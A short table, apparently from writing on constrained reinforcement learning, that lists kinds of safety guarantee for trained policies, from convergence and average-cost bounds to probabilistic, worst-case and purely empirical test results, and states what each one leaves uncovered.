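| Safety at convergence | If training continues until it converges, the resulting policy's expected cost is within the limit; earlier policies may exceed it. |
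| Average over policies | The expected costs of all the policies tried average out to within the limit; the last policy may exceed it. |
| Average over prompts | The average harm score is within the limit for prompts like those in training; some prompts may always get harmful responses. |
| Probability of a safe trajectory | Over the assumed starting states, an episode stays safe from beginning to end with probability at least 1 − δ. |
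| Average over the worst episodes | The worst 10% of episodes have an average cost within the limit; some of them may exceed it. |
| Almost-sure | Under the assumed model, an exactly optimal policy stays within its budget with probability one; a trained policy may not. |
| Worst-case | Every trajectory that the assumed model allows stays within the limit; the guarantee doesn't cover events outside the model. |
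| Test result without a theorem | In n test episodes from each of m independently trained policies, no episode had a violation. |
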